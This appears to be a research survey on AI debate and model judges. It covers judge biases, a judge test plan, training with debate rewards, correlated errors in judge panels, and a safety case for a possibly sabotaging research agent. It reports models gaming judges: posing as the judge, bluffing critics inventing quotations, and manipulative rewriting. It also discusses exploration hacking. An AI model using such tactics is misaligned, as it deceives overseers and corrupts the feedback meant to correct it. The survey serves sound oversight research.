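In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, human judges who got a debate wrong had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of cases. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. (A single verdict could involve several errors.) Khan and colleagues attributed most wrong verdicts to the debater with the right answer, who had often failed to quote a passage that settled the question. Before replacing a judge, a designer should therefore check whether the decisive evidence appeared in the debate.

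In the 2018 proposal, exposing one misleading argument is enough to defeat an opponent who made several, a rule that people may find unnatural. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice exposed the weaker of Bob's two points, the judge might still believe the more emotionally convincing one. They suggested explaining the rule to judges.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could win votes. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Four debates were ordinary. In another 64, a model had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgment, using early framing, greater length, faulty logic or technical-sounding language. The researchers applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the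 false side in others.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each kind for any single estimate to be statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show which kinds work.

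Six language models judged each rewritten debate first. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and a random attempt would probably have a smaller effect. However, a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works, and could choose manipulations based on the actual judge's reactions.

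The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the other side's, so nobody in the debate could point out the faulty logic or empty jargon. Such rebuttal is the main protection debate is supposed to provide. The result shows that people respond to presentation when the opponent does not address it.

The title overstates this evidence. The study had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show that debate is worse than one-sided advice, or even that debate fails to reduce the effect of manipulation. The same rewriting might have swayed people more if they had heard only one side. This is plausible because Rahman and colleagues found losses with consultancy, although their task was different.

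Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The true side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so the difference may be due to those stories being easier rather than to the speaking order.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side when asked after their verdict. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but careful readers may just be more likely to mention it, so a designer would have to test the instruction.

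Larger experiments on persuasion help explain why length matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

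The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could barely tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other party had lied was 0.05.

These conversations had no opponent and mostly concerned opinions without a right answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They still give reason to set equal word limits, so that neither side wins by volume, and to have someone other than the judge check factual claims. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that doesn't protect a judge who decides immediately.

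### What sways a model judge

Model judges' decisions also depend on which model is arguing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, used 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 judge set-ups decided between them. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate should have won half of its cases if only the merits had counted. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

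These cases have no agreed right answer, so the win rates do not show whether persuasion made the verdicts better or worse. A judge should respond to a good argument. A low win rate for the stronger advocate can mean either that the judge is relying on its own analysis or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

Suttle and Lillis separated these explanations with two more tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties, and in the other, they gave the judge a single argument against the answer it had reached alone. The table shows four of the set-ups.

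| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60.3% | 18.1% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17.2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 68.5% | 24.1% | 74% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 57.8% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano was close to choosing at random between two arguments, although it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. Its verdict depended on the order of the arguments more than half of the time, and a single argument usually changed its answer. Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts.

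The way a designer asks for the judge's prior belief can also change the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw an opposing argument in a fresh conversation, and 55% of the time when the conversation included its earlier answer, perhaps because it treated the argument as an objection from a user it should please. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its answer when the conversation included its earlier one.

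Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight model judges on 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult to compare. Swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. They also added harmless padding to answers, and their measure of length bias was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

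More accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, with a correlation of −0.957, although this comes from eight models on one set of questions. Across four sets of questions, no judge was best on all of them, and upgrading from one MiniMax release to the next never produced a statistically significant gain. These judges compared finished answers instead of debates, so the results are a reason to test a debate judge for the same biases, but they don't show how large those biases will be.

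### A test plan for the judge

1. **Include cases with known answers.** The questions collected for testing the protocol will do, as long as the judge starts out wrong on a good share of them. Keep adding a few such cases during use without telling the judge which they are. For each wrong verdict, record whether the decisive evidence appeared in the debate.
2. **Record beliefs beforehand.** Ask for an answer and a confidence before showing any arguments. With a model, do this in a separate conversation. Then count corrected answers and lost answers separately, because a small net gain can hide many right answers that the debate reversed.
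3. **Swap the order.** Give a model each debate in both orders, and split human judges between the two. With two possible answers, a changed verdict means that one of the two was wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the rate of change. A model that changes 14% of its verdicts is wrong at least 7% of the time. This works even on questions nobody can answer, though a consistent judge can still be consistently wrong. In use, treat a changed verdict as no verdict.
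4. **Vary the length.** Add text without new evidence to the true side in half of the debates and to the false side in the other half. If verdicts move towards the longer side, enforce equal word limits and test again. A few other changes of style, approved in advance, can test for the effects that Liu and colleagues studied. Let the opponent respond to them.
5. **Set a confidence threshold.** Choose it on one set of cases and check it on another, reporting both the accuracy of the verdicts that pass and the share that do. If only 27.6% pass, it takes about 360 cases to get 100 confident verdicts. Check the threshold on the manipulated debates too, since a persuasive false argument can raise confidence as well as change the answer. Decide in advance who reviews the rest.
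6. **Keep the raw output and repeat the tests.** In the debate software that Yang and colleagues used, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and nobody could tell afterwards how often this had happened. Count unreadable verdicts separately. Repeat the tests after any change to the judge, and regularly while a debater is learning from the judge's verdicts, because it may find errors that no earlier test covered.

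## Training a model with debate verdicts as the reward

Researchers have to run the training to find out whether a critic will keep a model from learning to exploit the judge, because testing the judge beforehand cannot show this. Several groups ran such training in 2026.

### The training loop

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a single model plays both Alice and Bob. Each mathematics problem goes through these steps:

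1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and her solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. In some versions, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
5. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
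6. Training makes the responses that earned more points more likely. The judge never changes.

To compare responses, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to the end. Suppose it picks Bob's critique, and four versions earn him rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All four criticize the same solution, so apart from chance in the votes, the differences in reward come from the critiques. The model learns to write more critiques like the one that earned 0.75.

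After training, the developers keep only Alice's first response. Bob is there to make her reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues accept that he may lie, as long as her solutions improve.

### Why a fixed judge gets worse

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of those. Another 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge approves 20% of those. The remaining 2% are wrong in an unusual way that the judge always approves. A simple model of training multiplies each group's share of the answers by its approval rate at every update, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

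| Updates | Right answers | Ordinary errors | Unusual errors | Judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 90% |
| 20 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 40 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 97% |

Accuracy rises at first because ordinary errors earn the least reward and soon disappear. Unusual errors earn a reward of 1 and right answers earn 0.9, so the model then shifts toward unusual errors and accuracy falls. The judge doesn't change during training, and its approval rate keeps rising.

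A critic prevents this if it brings the judge's approval of the unusual errors below its approval of right answers.

### Judge hacking without a critic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, then compared the answers with correct ones that neither the model nor the judge had seen. After two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

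Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a short format without extended reasoning. A judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers, so the gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Judge hacking can therefore widen the gap most on problems the model usually gets wrong. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time on a related set of questions, and the gap was only 9 points.

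Zhou greatly reduced the judge's errors by making it write down its own answer before comparing. The judge then approved 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9% even when it had been told to recompute the solution. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the model earned a reward only if the two answers matched. The judge then approved none of about 380 wrong answers, even after training. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, and on programming problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse. The remedy is therefore least useful when the judge is weak for the task, which is when overseers most need help.

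In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models against various judges, for a total of 12 pairings. Wang measured how far training had fooled each judge with

fooled fraction = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

where *f* is the share of wrong answers the judge approves and *f*₀ is that share before training. One judge went from approving 26.5% of wrong answers to 86%, which gives (0.86 − 0.265) / 0.735, or 0.81.

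The judges' approval rates rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts were responsible for that model's smaller gains. The smaller model gained no detectable accuracy with either reward. The reward hacks were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41.

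Two of the smallest judges reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 within about 20 training steps, while the best judge took about 90 steps or more. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69. Judge size was a poor predictor, as three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Wang also found that a judge with a larger lead over the model could be fooled sooner, but 12 pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the lead. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges overseeing strong models.

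Some judge errors affect a model's answers to new questions much more than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly approved a particular answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a whole kind of question spread to new questions of that kind. The training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the model had answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. It could still give the right answers, and did so 94% of the time when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

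### What a critic changed

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early success, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to argue about short stories. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants made no clear difference. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story. But the experimenters assigned each debater a side, so the results could not show whether training on debates improves a model's own answers.

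Kenton and colleagues tested this directly by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The table shows its highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

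| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Using their unrounded figures:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is very uncertain. Only one model was trained on the true answers. If its real peak was at the low end of the 95% interval (75.85%), debate recovered about 66% of the gap. The interval is also too narrow because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

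The more important result is that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. This helps an overseer who doesn't have the true answers and so would not know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, the correlation between verdicts and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.52. A judge that approves all 70 right answers and 28 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.22, although 72% of its verdicts are correct. In the study, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

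Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The comparison is imperfect. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers made each update four times smaller, and only about half of the training examples were Alice's solutions. Slower learning can itself delay judge hacking, so Bob's participation may not explain all of the delay.

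### Weaker judges and models told to lie

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Judge hacking then came sooner, but a critique slowed it, and adding a rebuttal slowed it more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge because the critique already kept that judge reliable.

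The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But she learned to ignore the instruction because right answers earned more reward. Her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge, although the judge became less reliable.

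This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training.

### Critics that bluff

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob also learned to hack the judge. His critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. He has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any objection. The researchers fixed the hacking by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked about equally well, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

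The limit did not make Bob honest. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Some of his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and others were to attack, but he ended up behaving the same way under both because the reward was the same.

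Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and others (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model on easier competition problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to call both correct and incorrect solutions wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

A model can improve even while its judge gets worse, as long as right solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of Alice's solutions are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 84% of the time, and Alice's average reward is 0.5 higher for a right solution than for a wrong one. If a bluffing critic lowers the two approval rates to 45% and 5%, the judge is correct only 55% of the time, but the difference in average reward is still 0.4.

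There are several possible reasons why the judge held up better in one experiment than in the other:

- **Easy problems.** Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems. A critic that finds few real errors has to invent some in order to win. But their own critic did the same on harder problems when it had no length limit, so easy problems are not necessary for this failure.
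- **A weak judge.** Wells and others also tried a judge as strong as the debaters. The critic exploited it more slowly, but in the same way.
- **The last word.** Wells and others suspected that the critic benefits from speaking last. Bob also speaks last in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed reliable, so this cannot be enough to cause the failure.
- **Length.** Wells and others allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words. This is the best-supported explanation, because removing the limit reproduced the failure in the other experiment.

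Length may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments also used different models and instructions, and Wells and others reported a single run of each type.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training both sides is expensive and hard to balance. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to test protocols. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model estimate how likely each solution was to be right after each exchange. They could then simulate a better proposer by drawing *n* solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. If no scores are tied, the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom of 50 wins with probability

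(*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*

The top solution wins 18% of the time with *n* = 10, compared with 2% with *n* = 1. Reversing the ranking in the same calculation simulates a better critic.

On programming problems, selecting by the judge's score alone produced more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critic fixed this. Making the critic better at winning had no detectable effect on accuracy on programming problems, logic puzzles, or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but not with proofs.

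If this holds in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid training one that bluffs. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic. One possible explanation is that selection can only find a convincing solution to one problem at a time, while a model in training can learn a trick that works on every problem, such as posing as the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to expose it.

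The Arcadia study's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, too few to detect small benefits from a better critic. The debaters alone cost about $500 per problem, which is cheap only compared with training a large model.

### From debate training to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, perhaps by faking results. The agent works offline for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset its data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they try to put an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong.

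The developers cannot check most of the answers directly, so they have to show two things. The first is that a debate gives nearly the same answers as working through the full tree of arguments it stands in for. The second is that working through the full tree would usually give the right answer.

| Assumption | What the training experiments add |
|---|---|
| Debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn more | Little: models told to lie stopped lying, but the instruction was easy to unlearn |
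| Neither debater could do better with another strategy | Some support: neither made consistent progress against slightly older or newer versions of the other after about 40% of training |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Nothing: competition problems have fairly short solutions |
| The judge has few systematic errors | Evidence against: both Alice and Bob found errors to exploit |
| Accuracy holds while training continues during use | Some support: accuracy stayed near its peak, but on one kind of problem |
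| The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | Nothing: this depends on where the agent works |

The first assumption rules out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Training made Alice honest only because she sometimes gave a right answer despite her instructions and was rewarded for it. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for exploration hacking by training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward falls. But Bob can also lower her reward by bluffing, so a fall would be hard to interpret.

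On the fourth assumption, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Yue and Vance's results broadly support this distinction. They also show that just 11 wrong verdicts among 750 training questions were enough to make a model give up a whole category.

The case also requires an error rate low enough for the agent's job. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a 12-hour run, and sabotage would require at least 30 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent makes about 10 errors per run, well below 30. At 2%, it makes about 40, which could be enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume every error is harmful because they cannot tell which ones are harmless. The best model in the debate experiment still got a quarter of its problems wrong, although most of these errors were probably due to a lack of skill.

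Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Guan and Hou had trouble training. The Gemini results come from a simpler protocol, so they can show that debate training is workable but cannot provide the proof that the safety case needs.

### Signs of judge hacking and when to stop

The reward on new problems is not a useful warning sign that the model is learning to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that this reward rose along with the reward on training problems, probably because a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on others too. The table lists better warning signs.

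| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Approval rises but accuracy on hidden questions does not | Zhou; Wang; Kenton and colleagues, without a critic, after accuracy had peaked |
| Solutions address the judge or pose as the judge | Kenton and colleagues, without a critic |
| The judge's explanations become short and repeat the solution | Kenton and colleagues, mainly without a critic |
| The critic stops conceding, or invents quotations | Kenton and colleagues, with a critic |
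| The judge rejects more right answers | Wells and others |
| Refusals cluster in one kind of question | Yue and Vance |

Checking for the first sign requires a set of questions with known answers, kept out of training. Developers should score the model's most likely answer to each question, not a random sample of its answers. In two of Wang's pairings, accuracy on random samples rose by 13 and 23 points while accuracy on the most likely answers barely changed, because the model had become more consistent but not detectably more capable.

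With 1,000 hidden questions and an accuracy near 75%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 2.7 points in either direction. A sensible rule is to stop training when accuracy has been clearly below its best at two checks in a row, and go back to the best saved version. Developers should also stop if the judge approves wrong answers as often as right ones, because the reward then contains no information about correctness. A rise in the share of wrong answers approved is a reason to check more often, but not always to stop. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before accuracy on the training samples peaked.

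One run without clear judge hacking is not enough to approve a training set-up. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, three runs showed clear judge hacking and two did not.

On tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using the verdicts of a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. Such a judge may miss many errors. In Zhou's experiment, a much larger judge that had played no part in training approved 77% of the wrong answers. If the task allows it, the stronger judge should commit to its own answer before it sees the model's.

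## Choosing panel members whose errors differ

A panel protects against one judge's systematic errors only if an answer that fools that judge does not fool most of the others. This matters most for panels whose members vote without conferring.

### The jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

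Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90.1% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if each judge is usually wrong. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five independent judges is right 31.7% of the time.

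Shared errors reduce or remove the gain from using a panel. Suppose the five judges vote independently on half of the questions, but on the other half they all give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 0.5 × 83.7% + 0.5 × 70% = 76.8% of the time. If the judges always give the same verdict, the panel is no better than one judge.

A panel can also be less accurate than its best member when errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. With independent errors and two equally likely answers, the most accurate rule weights each judge's vote by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's accuracy. The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the panel should always follow the first judge.

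### Counting effective votes

One measure of shared errors is the correlation between two judges' marks, where each verdict is marked 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If two judges are each wrong on 80 of 400 questions, and both are wrong on 48, the correlation is (48/400 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. Independent judges with the same error rates would both be wrong on about 16.

For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

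effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of these *k* votes. This number stays below 1/*r* however many judges join.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this calculation to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their errors on one task had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five of these judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and a panel of any size with that correlation could be worth at most 2.56.

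The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose three judges answer ten questions. Each pair of judges is wrong together on a different two questions, and all three are right on the other four. Each judge is right 60% of the time and the panel has 2.25 effective votes, but its majority is right only 40% of the time. An overseer therefore has to measure the majority's accuracy as well.

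### What nine judges added

Kohli used three sets of 1,000 questions. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for an event. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli then simulated how accurate the judges' majority vote would have been if they had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

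| Questions | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulation and never clearly beat its best member. The judges' agreement was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among independent judges would have been. On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

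Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. All nine judges missed the ground truth on 51 MNLI questions, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen it. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges compare two responses and the better one is known, it was worth 1.99.

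Kohli drew labels at random from the hundred answers to each question and estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of questions. This comparison favours people because the ground truth is the answer most of them gave, so a mistake that most people shared would count as correct.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern without knowing the right answers. Another weights judges by their accuracy on labelled questions. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation on any task. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI questions, so the difficulty was usually in telling which judge was right.

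### Whether better models share fewer errors

More capable models seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, with 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, with 349 models. Random choice would give 33% and 13%. Even judges with nothing in common can agree more often than chance when a wrong answer is tempting, but the effect on a panel's vote is the same.

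On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

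A newer panel shows the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 recent models from ten providers on questions from Kohli's three sources. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. Some of the increase may come from including several models from the same provider.

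### Juries against the best single judge

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on deciding whether a solution matched a reference answer. The best single judge was right in 89.55% of 64,824 judgments. The ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best jury gained 0.06 points over the best single judge, which could easily be chance, and it needed three times as many model calls. However, all five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so the experiment did not test a varied panel.

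In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with a different kind of judge, a decision model called Jev. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. They tested the judges on nine collections of work that people had already rated, such as essays and chatbot replies.

A jury of the three language models never significantly beat the best single judge, and on essays by language learners it was 12.8 points worse. Picking the best judge on the same items used for the comparison favours that judge, but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On 84 items that Jev got wrong with especially high confidence, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected from their general tendencies. For a second decision model, the figures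 were 86.5% and 47.9%.

The judges may have shared these errors because they all read the same descriptions of the rating criteria, while the human raters had each benchmark's original guidance. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions among the raters could explain part of the result, though they did not test this. If so, improving the instructions would help, but adding judges would not.

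### Why an earlier study favoured panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that a panel of three smaller models outperformed a single large judge, GPT-4, which was not on the panel. The table shows agreement with human judgments on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
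|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Most of the panel's advantage disappears against its own best member. GPT-4 did unusually badly at this task, apparently because it second-guessed the reference answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

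The panel also cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4, reduced the effect of a model favouring its own answers, and beat each of its members at ranking a handful of chatbots. The study is good evidence that a cheap panel can replace an expensive judge, which is compatible with Kohli's finding that a panel may do no better than its best member.

### What could make errors differ

A model's company is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ from another model's, although panels are usually chosen by company. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93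 effective votes.

A judge's model family is still worth considering, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family. A panel should leave out close relatives of the model whose work it is judging, or at least not give them a majority.

Changing the prompt does not seem to help either. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the options or made the models' outputs more random, the panel was still worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Asking one model several times is worse still. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes.

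Better evidence has a much larger effect. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models check factual claims, some of which contained a changed number or name. Without references, all three accepted a claim with a changed number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and a claim with a changed name 18.1 times as often. When given a trusted reference for each claim, the models never unanimously accepted a false one.

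That is a best case, because the experimenters knew that the references were correct and relevant. With references from an ordinary text search, the judges still accepted fewer false claims than with none, but they also rejected more true ones. All three judges saw the same reference, so a misleading one could fool all of them at once. The experiment shows that evidence prevents errors, but it didn't test whether giving members different evidence makes their errors differ.

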